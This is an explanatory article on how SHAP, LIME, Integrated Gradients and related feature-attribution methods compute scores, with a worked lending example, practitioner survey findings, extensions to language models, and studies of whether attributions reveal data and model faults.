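# How practitioners use SHAP, LIME and other feature-attribution tools, and where the tools break down

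## How do SHAP and LIME turn a prediction into feature scores?

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each of its inputs a score. A trained model is a function, fitted to past examples, that takes a row of data and returns a prediction. The entries in the row are the model's features. For a lender, the features might be an applicant's income, debts and age, and the prediction might be a credit score or a probability of default. An attribution divides a single prediction among the features, and features that lowered the prediction get negative scores.

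Linear models hardly need feature-attribution tools. They multiply each feature by a fixed coefficient and add up the results, so anybody can work out what income contributed. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees have no single coefficient for income, because they combine the outputs of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, each a small flow chart of questions about the features. The need for attribution tools comes up often with tree models, which *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes as the most popular non-linear models in practical use.

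A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a loan applicant scored 80. A global explanation summarises the model over many predictions. The two can differ, because a feature that matters a lot across all loans may have had no effect on one applicant's score.

LIME and SHAP, the two best-known tools, both start by explaining a single prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They also pointed out that LIME and five other methods give explanations of the same form, a base number plus one score for every feature that is present. The methods differ in how they calculate the scores.

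A small example shows how much that can matter. Suppose a lender's model has two yes-or-no features. Income is 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. Debt is 1 for *low* debt and 0 for high debt, so that 1 is the favourable value both times. The model is

score = 20 + 30·income + 10·debt + 20·income·debt

and it has only four possible outputs.

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (low) | 0 (high) | 20 |
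| 1 (high) | 0 (high) | 50 |
| 0 (low) | 1 (low) | 30 |
| 1 (high) | 1 (low) | 80 |

The applicant has a high income and low debt, and scores 80. The explanation compares this prediction with a baseline, here someone with neither advantage, who scores 20, so there are 60 points to explain. High income alone adds 30 points and low debt alone adds 10. The other 20 appear only when both advantages are present, and nothing in the model assigns them to one feature or the other. Without this interaction, the model would be linear and there would be little disagreement about how to divide the points.

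### LIME: a simple model fitted nearby

LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, is based on the idea that a complicated function may be almost linear over a small enough region. It fits a simple linear model to the complicated model's predictions near a single input and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

1. Alter the input. LIME represents the input as a string of ones, one for each component a person could recognise, and produces many copies in which it has switched a random selection of the ones to zeros. A one keeps the original component and a zero removes it. In a text the components are words; in an image they are patches of similar pixels, which LIME greys out.
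2. Query the model. LIME runs every altered copy through the original model and records the output. It needs no other access, which is what "model-agnostic" means.
3. Weight the copies by closeness. A copy at distance D from the original gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where the user's choice of width σ decides how fast the weight drops with distance.
4. Fit a sparse linear model. LIME first picks a fixed number K of features using the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits those K by weighted least squares.
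5. Read off the coefficients. They are the feature scores.

The time LIME takes to explain a prediction does not depend on the size of the training data. Using 5,000 altered copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. A prediction from Inception, a large image-recognition network, took around ten minutes because each query took much longer.

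For the lending model there are only four possible copies, so the table above already holds every query LIME could make. LIME then fits a + b·income + c·debt to the four scores. We first assume that all four count equally. High income adds 50 − 20 = 30 points when debt is high and 80 − 30 = 50 when debt is low, so the best-fitting b is the average, 40. Low debt adds 30 − 20 = 10 points when income is low and 80 − 50 = 30 when income is high, so c is 20. The intercept a is 15. This fitted model predicts 15, 55, 35 and 75 where the true scores are 20, 50, 30 and 80. It misses every score by five points, including the applicant's own, because it gives income the same effect at both debt levels, while in the lending model that effect depends on debt.

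Now let the weight of the most distant point, (0,0), fall to zero. Three points remain and there are three numbers to fit, so the fit is exact:

- a + b + c = 80
- a + b = 50
- a + c = 30

Subtracting the second line from the first gives c = 30, and subtracting the third from the first gives b = 50, which leaves a = 0. The scores for income and debt have changed from 40 and 20 to 50 and 30, although the model and the applicant are the same. LIME's weighting formula gives scores between these extremes. If D is straight-line distance, a width of σ = 1 gives about 44.6 for income and 24.6 for debt, and σ = 0.5 gives about 49.6 and 29.6.

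The coefficients of 50 and 30 are how far this applicant's prediction would fall if one feature changed and the other stayed the same. It would drop from 80 to 30 without the income and to 50 without the low debt. The coefficients add up to 80, although only 60 points separate the applicant from the baseline, because each includes the whole 20-point interaction. LIME doesn't require the coefficients to add up to that gap. The user also sets the width σ, and Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weighting and penalty are chosen heuristically.

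Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will be faithful to it, though LIME can measure the linear model's error on the altered copies and report it to the user. The components may also be unable to represent what the model is responding to. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" is responding to the tint of the whole picture, which a list of present and absent patches can't express.

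### Shapley values: an average over every order

SHAP scores features using a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. In SHAP, the participants are the features. They are added one at a time, and each gets credit for the resulting change in the model's output. Because that change depends on which features are already present, the rule averages each feature's credit over every possible order.

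Two features can arrive in two orders. If income comes first, the score goes from 20 to 50 and then, with debt, to 80, so income earns 30 and debt earns 30. If debt comes first, the score goes from 20 to 30 and then to 80, so debt earns 10 and income earns 50. Averaging the two:

- income: (30 + 50) / 2 = 40
- debt: (30 + 10) / 2 = 20

These add up to 60, which is exactly the gap. The general formula for feature i, among a set N of d features, is

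φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of ( |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here S is a group of features that does not include i, and |S| is its size. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. The second is how much i adds when it joins S. With two features, this probability is 1/2 for the empty group and 1/2 for the group containing the other feature, which gives the averages above.

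The rule is attractive because it is the only one that satisfies four modest-looking axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the whole gain. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that always add the same amount. The null-player axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never adds anything. Additivity requires that if a game is the sum of two games, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two. Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out the proof that only one rule meets all four in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and the lending model illustrates it. The model's gain over the baseline has three terms. The term worth 30 involves only income, so debt is a null player and income gets all 30. By the same argument, debt gets all 10 of its own term. The two features are interchangeable in the term worth 20, so symmetry gives each of them 10. By additivity,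 the total scores are 40 for income and 20 for debt. Any game can be split into terms of this kind, so the axioms determine the scores in every case.

The even split comes from the symmetry axiom rather than from an inspection of the model. Someone who thought income deserved most of the joint 20 points would be disputing that axiom, not the arithmetic.

Lundberg and Lee reach the same result from a slightly different set of properties. Local accuracy means that the base number and the scores add up to the model's output. Equal-weight LIME lacked this property in the example above, where the total was 75 instead of 80. Missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same, regardless of the other features, that feature's score must not decrease.

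### What it means for a feature to be absent

The axioms do not specify the formula's value function, v(S), which is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. In the lending example, an absent feature was set to its baseline value, so v was easy to work out: 20 with no features, 50 with income alone, 30 with debt alone, and 80 with both. Real models rarely accept a row with missing values, so the user has to decide what to put in place of the absent features.

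SHAP usually fills in missing features from a background dataset, a set of rows used in place of a single baseline. To find v of income alone, the program combines the applicant's income with every other feature from the first background row and runs the model on this composite. It repeats this for each background row and averages the outputs. When no features are known, this average is the model's mean output over the background rows, called the base value. By efficiency, the scores add up to the prediction minus the base value, which is the property of SHAP that people quote most often. If the background is one row scoring 20, the scores add up to 80 − 20 = 60. A different background would give a different base value and different scores.

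The documentation for the SHAP Python package suggests that the whole training set can serve as background data for small problems. For larger ones, it recommends a single reference row or a few summary rows from a clustering algorithm.

Filling gaps this way yields marginal Shapley values, which ignore whether the borrowed values are compatible with the known ones. Conditional Shapley values instead average the model's output only over cases that resemble the applicant on the known features. The two agree when the features are independent and generally differ otherwise. SHAP has been ambiguous between them from the start. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional average but, because that average is hard to estimate, approximated it by assuming independent features, which turns it into the marginal one. Others have since added more options, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira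 e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) lists seven ways to represent an absent feature, each with its own Shapley values. A feature's SHAP value therefore means little unless one knows which value function produced it.

### Why exact scores are expensive, and two ways around it

The sum in Shapley's formula runs over every group of features. A set of d features has 2ᵈ groups, so each added feature doubles the number. Ten features make 1,024 groups, and twenty make 1,048,576. Each group needs one run of the model for each background row, so a model with twenty features and 100 background rows would need about 105 million runs to explain the prediction for a single applicant. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at around twenty features. Lundberg and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard for models in general, which means that no known method avoids this kind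 of rapid growth in computation.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the original paper, works for any model and gets by with a sample of the groups. It follows the outline of LIME: switch features on and off, query the model, fit a weighted linear model, and read off the coefficients. What changes is the weighting. A group of size s among d features gets the weight

π(s) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, s) · s · (d − s) )

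where C(d, s) is the number of groups of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and no penalty for complexity, a regression over all the groups returns the Shapley values exactly. The weights look nothing like LIME's. With ten features, a group of one gets 70 times the weight of a group of five, and so does a group of nine. Closeness to the applicant has dropped out of it; the groups that count most are those that show a feature nearly alone or nearly the last to arrive. For the empty group and the full group the formula divides by zero, and KernelSHAP treats that infinite weight as a command to match those two outputs exactly.

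In the lending example, the fit must therefore pass through 20 and 80, which forces b + c = 60. Income alone gains 30 and debt alone gains 10. These two remaining groups have equal weight, so the fit minimizes (30 − b)² + (10 − c)². The two scores must exceed the solo gains by 20 points in total, and the sum of squares is smallest when each exceeds its gain by 10. That gives b = 40 and c = 20 again.

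By default, SHAP's KernelExplainer evaluates 2,048 groups plus two for each feature. An R implementation, kernelshap's *Kernel SHAP*, evaluates every group for models with up to eight features and samples groups for larger models. Sampling makes the computation feasible, but it can still be slow. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions of a ten-feature credit model, or roughly ten seconds for each. Because of sampling, a second run can also return somewhat different scores. Users could easily overlook that, since version 0.47, KernelExplainer has kept only the ten strongest features by default. In a model with thirty features, a score of zero may therefore mean only that the feature was not among the top ten.

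TreeSHAP works only on tree-based models, but it gives exact answers. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) builds on the fact that the value function is easy to compute for a decision tree. At a question about a known feature, the calculation follows the branch that matches the applicant's answer. At a question about an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results in proportion to the number of training rows that went each way. Repeating this for every group of features would take exponential time. But the groups differ only in which branches they follow, so TreeSHAP goes through the tree once and tracks what share of the groups would reach each point. It keeps a separate tally for each group size because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size.

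For T trees with at most L leaves each, a maximum depth D, and M features, the number of steps drops from the order of T·L·2ᴹ to the order of T·L·D². With 100 features and a depth of 10, the last factor falls from about 10³⁰ to 100. Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of that depth took 0.08 seconds. The results also have no sampling noise. The longer 2019 paper estimated that methods treating the model as a black box would have needed almost two days of processor time for one kidney-disease dataset, and would have returned only approximations.

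Before TreeSHAP, the only tree-specific way to explain a single prediction, apart from listing the questions on its path, was a heuristic by Ando Saabas. It follows the path down the tree once and credits each feature with the change in expected output at its question. This amounts to using one order of arrival, whereas Shapley's rule averages over all of them. The 2018 paper shows the problem with a toy model of disease risk. The risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and the four combinations are equally common, so the average is 20. The tree's first question is about fever. For a patient with both symptoms, expected risk rises from 20 to 40 at the fever question and to 80 at the cough question, so the Saabas method gives fever 20 and cough 40, while Shapley's rule gives each 30.

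If the risk is raised by 10 for anyone with a cough, cough matters more than before, and a newly trained tree splits on it first. The average is now 25, and the path runs from 25 to 50 to 90. The Saabas score for cough falls from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. The consistency property rules out this failure, which comes only from the order of the splits. When the researchers showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise between the symptoms, equal shares were the most common answer.

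TreeSHAP also depends on the choice of value function. The SHAP documentation describes two modes. One computes marginal values using a background dataset, for which the documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random rows. The other uses the training-row counts stored in the tree, as in the procedure above. Since version 0.47, the software has chosen the mode based on whether the user supplies a background dataset, so two analysts with the same model can get different quantities from nearly the same line of code.

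### Integrated Gradients

Neural networks allow a different shortcut, because they have gradients: one can compute how fast the output changes as each input changes. The gradient at the input itself makes a poor score. Suppose a model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the entire output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by adding up gradients along the whole straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

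IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, which is the counterpart of efficiency.

Applying Integrated Gradients to the lending model requires letting income and debt take values between 0 and 1, even though they are yes-or-no features. Both equal α along the line from the baseline to the input. The gradient for income is 30 + 20α, which averages 40, and the gradient for debt is 10 + 20α, which averages 20. These scores match the Shapley values, but the two methods don't always agree. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first feature, because it is the smaller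 one all along the line. Shapley's rule gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. Most tabular work doesn't involve this choice because it uses tree models, whose output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

### Reading the standard plots

Most people see these scores in plots. A force plot shows a single prediction, starting at the base value and placing the scores end to end as bars, red for features that push the prediction up and blue for those that push it down, until they reach the model's output. The lending applicant's plot would start at 20, add a red bar of 40 points for income and another of 20 for debt, and end at 80. A waterfall plot shows the same scores with one feature per line.

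The summary plot, which SHAP's *API Reference* lists as the beeswarm plot, combines local explanations into a global one. Each feature has its own horizontal line, and the features are ordered from the largest total effect, ignoring sign, to the smallest. Each person in the dataset contributes one dot to each line. The dot's horizontal position shows the person's SHAP value for that feature, and its colour ranges from blue for a low feature value to red for a high one. Dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values. Lundberg and colleagues drew a summary plot for a mortality model fitted to 9,932 people from an American health survey. Age had the largest total effect, and its colours shaded smoothly from left to right. For blood pressure, most dots sat near zero, but a thin tail of red dots stretched far to the right. Blood pressure therefore mattered a great deal to the predictions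 for a few people, which a bar chart of average importance would have hidden.

A dependence plot shows one feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical, again with one dot per person. If the model treated the feature separately from all the others, the dots would form a clean line. Vertical scatter at a given value reveals interactions, and colouring the dots by a second feature can show whether that feature is involved. In the mortality model, colouring by age showed that high blood pressure added more to the predicted risk of younger people. The lending model would show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Against the (0,0) baseline, applicants with high income and high debt get 30 points for income, and those with high income and low debt get 40. The plot would therefore have two clusters at income = 1, one above the other, and colouring by debt would show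 which is which.

For tree models, the package can also compute SHAP interaction values, which separate each feature's main effect from its interactions with other features. Each pair's interaction is split equally between the two features. For the lending applicant, the main effects are 30 and 10, and each feature gets 10 from the interaction, so the values recover the terms of the original formula.

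All of these plots use the units of the model output being explained, which are not always the units a reader expects. For a yes-or-no classifier built with XGBoost, a popular tree library, SHAP by default explains the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Depending on the other features' scores, a score of 2 on that scale can raise the probability from 50% to 88% or from 88% to 98%.

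## What do practitioners use attribution tools for?

Data scientists use attribution scores to find out why a model makes mistakes, choose which features to keep, monitor a model after deployment, get it through an internal audit, persuade other people to trust it, and answer customers. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. About twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams had no explanation tools yet, so they could only describe what they hoped to do. The other thirty or so described what their organisations had tried.

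### What organisations wanted in 2020, and what they did

Most of the data scientists without tools struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. Attribution can narrow the search by showing which features pushed a prediction toward the wrong answer. If the lending model had given 80 points to an applicant who then defaulted, the 40 points for income would be a sensible place to start. Someone may have entered the income incorrectly, or the model may give too many points for high incomes that don't last.

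Practitioners also use attribution tools to choose features. One interviewee with 60 features wondered whether five would work as well. Practitioners can use a global ranking of SHAP values to find candidates to drop, but they still have to retrain the model without those features and compare its accuracy, because the scores describe only the existing model.

Several interviewees worried that the data a model receives after deployment can drift away from its training data. One organisation could already measure the drift in each feature, but wanted to know which drifting features had much influence on the predictions. A small shift in an influential feature such as income could change thousands of decisions, while a large shift in a feature whose SHAP values are all near zero may be harmless.

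Financial companies also had to put every deployed model through an internal audit by their risk and legal teams, following rules such as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing model risk. Part of the audit is judging whether the model is conceptually sound, and attribution lets a reviewer check whether it relies on features that a lender would consider relevant. Among other companies, one wanted to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another needed explanations to respond to customer complaints.

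The organisations that already had tools mostly used feature attribution, usually approximate Shapley values. Six of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list relied on feature scores. Loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators read the scores, but the most common users were engineers, who mainly used them as a sanity check before release. For example, engineers at a driver-monitoring company used heatmaps to see which part of the face their smile detector responded to, and a firm serving lenders had risk analysts review Shapley values before a credit model went live. One content-moderation team attacked its own model by altering the highest-scoring words in a post first, looking for the smallest edit that would change the model's decision.

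The alternatives to feature attribution were often harder to use. More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for estimating how much each training example had affected a prediction, but only one, an insurer, had deployed them. It hoped to show drivers how it had priced similar people. The calculation was too slow, and many of the examples it returned were anomalous drivers who had affected everyone's predictions but were unlike the other drivers.

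Few organisations showed these explanations to customers. The standard for a good explanation was the judgement of domain experts, and the scores often didn't match it, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern in the data. Engineers want to know about such patterns, but a company will hesitate to include one in a letter to an applicant. Some explanations also took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some risked leaking private data.

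None of this shows how common each practice was. Most of the organisations with tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. Fiddler Labs, a start-up that sells explanation software, led the interviews about unmet needs.

### Explaining a model to colleagues

Many people besides the engineer and the customer have to accept a model before anyone can use it. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and sorted the people involved into three roles. Builders design and test the model. Breakers, such as physicians, business analysts, product managers and auditors, know the subject or the law well enough to find fault with the model. Consumers, such as doctors and bank representatives, act on its predictions. One person can have more than one role.

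Much of the explaining happens before the model is built. A data scientist in finance would go through the list of available variables with the client's business staff and ask which ones they expected to matter. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors write a "white paper" together explaining what each feature means and why using it carries no legal risk. Everyone involved can later compare the model's attributions with what they already expected.

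After building a model, practitioners rank its features by importance and show the ranking to their colleagues. One consultant found the top features rather dull because they were usually obvious, though seeing them reassured the client that the model made sense. The fifth and sixth features were more likely to be new to the client and to be something the business could influence.

That consultant was using attribution to learn about the business rather than to check the model. Other interviewees built models mainly to learn from them in this way. A data scientist at a social media company had a model that predicted which users would come back, but cared less about its accuracy than about which parts of the service were associated with returning. An engineer working on oil pumps wanted to know which factor had made a pump fail, partly to prevent the next failure and partly to justify the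 cost of a shutdown to a manager. Like a developer who is debugging, these users need scores that describe the model correctly, but they also need the model to be right about the world.

Almost everyone Hong and colleagues interviewed wanted to establish trust in models, which often meant persuading other people. A data scientist in banking spent years giving internal audit, legal and fair-lending teams plots they could show their own superiors. As those teams came to trust the work, they let the modellers use more types of model, but their trust doesn't show that the models deserved it. Another interviewee, a user-experience designer, worried that people in an organisation accept a model because everyone around them has accepted it, and then base further assumptions on it.

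Consumers of explanations often wanted something more specific than a list of scores. When a bank refuses a loan, its sales representatives may want to know why even more than the customer does, because they want to turn the refusal into an approval. A senior data scientist in healthcare found that doctors had no use for a ranking of 200 features, or for the top ten if nobody could act on them. It took several discussions to learn that the doctors wanted the prediction to come with the five things they always looked at.

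Many of the model builders had experimented with LIME and SHAP to understand individual predictions, but complained that the methods were unstable and opaque. The data scientist in banking called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with the random seed and the choice of features. SHAP gave consistent results, but he wasn't sure that was good enough. Seventeen of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so most of the evidence here about auditors, doctors and sales staff comes from the people who build models for them.

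### How people choose the tools and check the results

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Twenty-four of them (70.6%) had used feature attribution. Respondents could give several answers to each question.

| Question | Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the goal? | Understanding patterns in data | 58.8% | 20 |
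| | Enhancing trust | 58.8% | 20 |
| | Debugging and improving the model | 52.9% | 18 |
| | Complying with regulations | 8.8% | 3 |
| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 18 |
| | Popular | 47.1% | 16 |
| | Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% | 10 |
| How did you check that the explanations were correct? | Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 15 |
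| | Ran sanity checks for the domain | 38.2% | 13 |
| | Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% | 12 |
| | Ran a user study | 11.8% | 4 |
| | Did not check | 23.5% | 8 |

With 34 respondents, each person accounts for about three percentage points, so small differences in the table mean nothing. Academics made up 70.6% of the sample and people in industry only 17.6% (six people), which probably explains why only three respondents mentioned regulation. A very large proportion of the practitioners in Hong and colleagues' earlier study, many of them in banking or healthcare, named compliance as a main reason for wanting explanations. The newer figure doesn't show that companies have stopped caring about compliance.

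More respondents chose a method because it was easy to use or popular than because it had rigorous backing. This is harder to explain by the number of academics in the sample, since one would expect academics to care more than most about rigor. Although some respondents chose by popularity, no technique had become standard, and the 24 users of feature attribution named 16 different ones. Eight of the 34 respondents said they hadn't known which explanation method to choose, and nine said they hadn't known how to set its parameters, such as the width σ in LIME.

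The answers about checking are more worrying. Eight respondents had not evaluated faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Three of them were unsure whether their explanations were correct, and the other five expected them to be because the explanations matched their existing beliefs. The most common check, comparing an explanation with expert knowledge, has a similar weakness. It tests whether the explanation is plausible, but a plausible explanation can be wrong about the model. A loan officer might accept an explanation that gives income the highest score because income ought to matter, even if the tool had made a mistake and the model were really relying on the applicant's postcode.

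Fifteen respondents said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation, and fifteen said they had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. Thirteen had trouble fitting the methods into their existing workflow.

Even so, 44.1% of respondents said that the explanations had helped significantly with their goals, and another 32.4% said they had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. They also cite earlier work in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations that they had misread. The question covered every kind of explanation method, and several respondents had used more than one, so the figures don't measure how helpful SHAP or LIME was in particular.

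Nine other survey respondents had used only glass-box models, which are simple enough to read directly. Seven of them said these models had helped significantly. Nine people are too few for a firm comparison, and they may have had easier problems, but they avoided the risk that a separate explanation would not match the model.

Explaining results to other people was also the main difficulty reported in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024), which is based on interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Ten of the 14 named communication with non-technical people as a challenge, and seven named the lack of a standard approach. Data scientists used LIME and Shapley values for technical and legal audiences. They had no standard method for end users, and several interviewees had no standard practice for any audience. Those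 who used SHAP or similar tools to meet legal requirements said that readers unfamiliar with the tools might still not understand the result.

Some teams respond by building their own explanations on top of the scores. One interviewee made custom dashboards for different audiences, and others turned predictions into rules or "what if" examples. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on industry practice, reports that since 2023 practitioners have increasingly customised SHAP and LIME explanations to emphasise the features that matter most to their audience. This may be what the doctors with their five things needed. Customising also means that someone decides what the reader will see, and leaving out a feature with a high score can make a faithful attribution misleading.

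### From text classifiers to large language models

Most of the work described so far concerns tables of data, but practitioners also commonly use these tools on text. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experts in language processing between December 2023 and September 2024, about two thirds from industry. Eight used SHAP-based methods, seven used LIME, and six used gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients. Their models detected hate speech, matched CVs to jobs and flagged misinformation. One expert found the scores helpful for seeing why a model accepted or rejected an insurance claim.

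Only four of the 15 considered their methods sufficient for their goals. This is compatible with the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which about three quarters of respondents had found explanations at least moderately helpful, because the questions were different and a tool can help with a job without being enough for it. Most of the experts in language processing wanted to justify a model's decisions to users, clients or regulators, which is a more demanding use than giving a developer a hint about where to look. They complained about slow computation, poorly maintained software and the lack of any agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Some also had to interpret scores in fields they didn't know. An engineer, for example, may not know whether a medical term should have a high score.

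Large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, make several of these problems worse. The experts told Dhaini and colleagues that their usual methods became infeasible at that size. Each altered copy of the input requires another run of the model, which takes a lot of computation. The features are tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and a long prompt has far more tokens than a typical loan application has features. Shapley's formula also requires numbers to subtract, such as a credit model's score, but a language model returns a paragraph or a program.

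One answer to the second problem is to measure how similar two outputs are. TokenSHAP removes different tokens from a prompt, runs the model on what remains, and compares each response with the full prompt's response. A token gets a high score if responses tend to be more similar to the original response when the token is present. Like KernelSHAP, TokenSHAP tests only a sample of the possible groups of tokens, but it still returns a separate score for every token, which makes the results hard to read. SyntaxSHAP uses a sentence's grammatical structure to decide which groups of words to test.

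*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses even larger units. Its tool, FeatureSHAP, divides a programming request into parts that a developer would recognise, such as the task description, a constraint on the input and the required function signature. It then removes or alters different combinations of parts, compares the resulting outputs, and gives each part a share of the total influence, with the shares adding up to 1. Larger units also reduce the amount of computation, since five parts have only 32 possible combinations.

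A developer might use the scores to find a requirement that had almost no influence on the generated code. Vitale and colleagues note that the code may fail to meet the requirement, or it may be correct but would have been the same without the requirement. The developer can't tell which from the score, so they still have to read or test the code.

To test FeatureSHAP, the researchers added irrelevant text to prompts and checked how much importance the tool gave it. Across four models and two tasks, writing code and summarising it, nonsense text got an average score between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for randomly assigned scores. This test is fairly easy to pass. The researchers kept only the cases in which the added text left the model's output exactly unchanged, so one of the comparisons that a Shapley value averages had to be zero. Random scores are also a weak baseline.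 In a second test, they used stray text from other prompts and asked another language model, GPT-5-mini, to guess the scores from the prompt and the output. Its average scores for the stray text ranged from 0.014 to 0.031, and FeatureSHAP's from 0.009 to 0.035. FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six of eight comparisons, but because an informed guess came so close, the test is weak evidence that the tool measured the model's behaviour.

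The researchers also surveyed 37 people, whom they describe as practitioners who regularly use language models for programming. Nearly half were PhD students, eight were master's students, and seven worked in industry. Each looked at six examples of highlighted input with the model's output, and rated whether the highlighted parts were the ones that mattered and whether the highlighting was useful. The median for both ratings was 4 out of 5. These ratings are opinions about how the highlighting looked, because the participants couldn't see what the model had depended on. The researchers didn't measure whether the highlighting helped participants catch mistakes. Some participants said it would help them write a better prompt. One was afraid of accepting code that handled the highlighted parts of a request well and overlooking what it did with the rest.

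## Do the tools help find faults in data and models?

An attribution score can point to a fault if it is high for a feature that should be irrelevant, or if it changes over time while the task stays the same. Somebody who knows the subject still has to recognize that the score is odd and trace the cause. In tests so far, the tools have been fairly good at confirming faults that people already suspected, but much less reliable at revealing ones that nobody had thought of.

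Some of the easiest faults to find are in tabular data. Suppose the lender's training data include the number of calls each borrower received from the debt-collection department. Only people who have missed payments get such calls, so the column reveals the outcome the model is meant to predict. Data scientists call this fault leakage. The model would do very well in testing, because the test data have the same column, but badly on new applicants, whom nobody has called yet. A global ranking of SHAP values would probably put the column at the top.

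*AquaSense-ICS* (2026) reports a fault in the first version of its dataset for monitoring water quality. The labels had been derived from some of the columns that the model received as inputs. Those columns and altered copies of them accounted for 99.7% of the total SHAP importance, so the model was mostly reconstructing the labelling rule. The fault was not apparent from the model's accuracy.

### The husky and the wolf

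In the best-known demonstration, from the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches of snow.

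| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment was an easy test of LIME. The snow was plainly visible, the two mistakes pointed to it, and almost half the students had thought of it unaided. All the students judged the same bad classifier, so the results don't show whether explanations would also have reduced their trust in a good one. The experiment also had no group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations.

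*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a larger study that included the husky-and-wolf task. Attribution again helped people detect the bias, and in another task it helped them learn an unfamiliar way of telling images apart. In a third task, none of the attribution methods helped people understand why a model failed on certain images. One suggested reason is that a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what about them matters. If the important regions of two classes look alike, knowing where those regions are doesn't explain how the model tells the classes apart.

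Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations could help people choose between two models that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". One was trained on the raw posts, which contain giveaways such as authors' names, and the other on a cleaned version. The model trained on raw posts was more accurate on the standard test (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of religious and atheist web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Most of the online workers who saw explanations for a few posts picked the model trained on cleaned posts, although they had no expertise in machine learning.

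Other workers improved the raw model by deleting words they considered irrelevant. Three rounds of deletions took just under 11 minutes in total and produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages. The workers knew enough about religion to see that an author's name shouldn't matter. With a medical or industrial model, they might not have known which words to delete.

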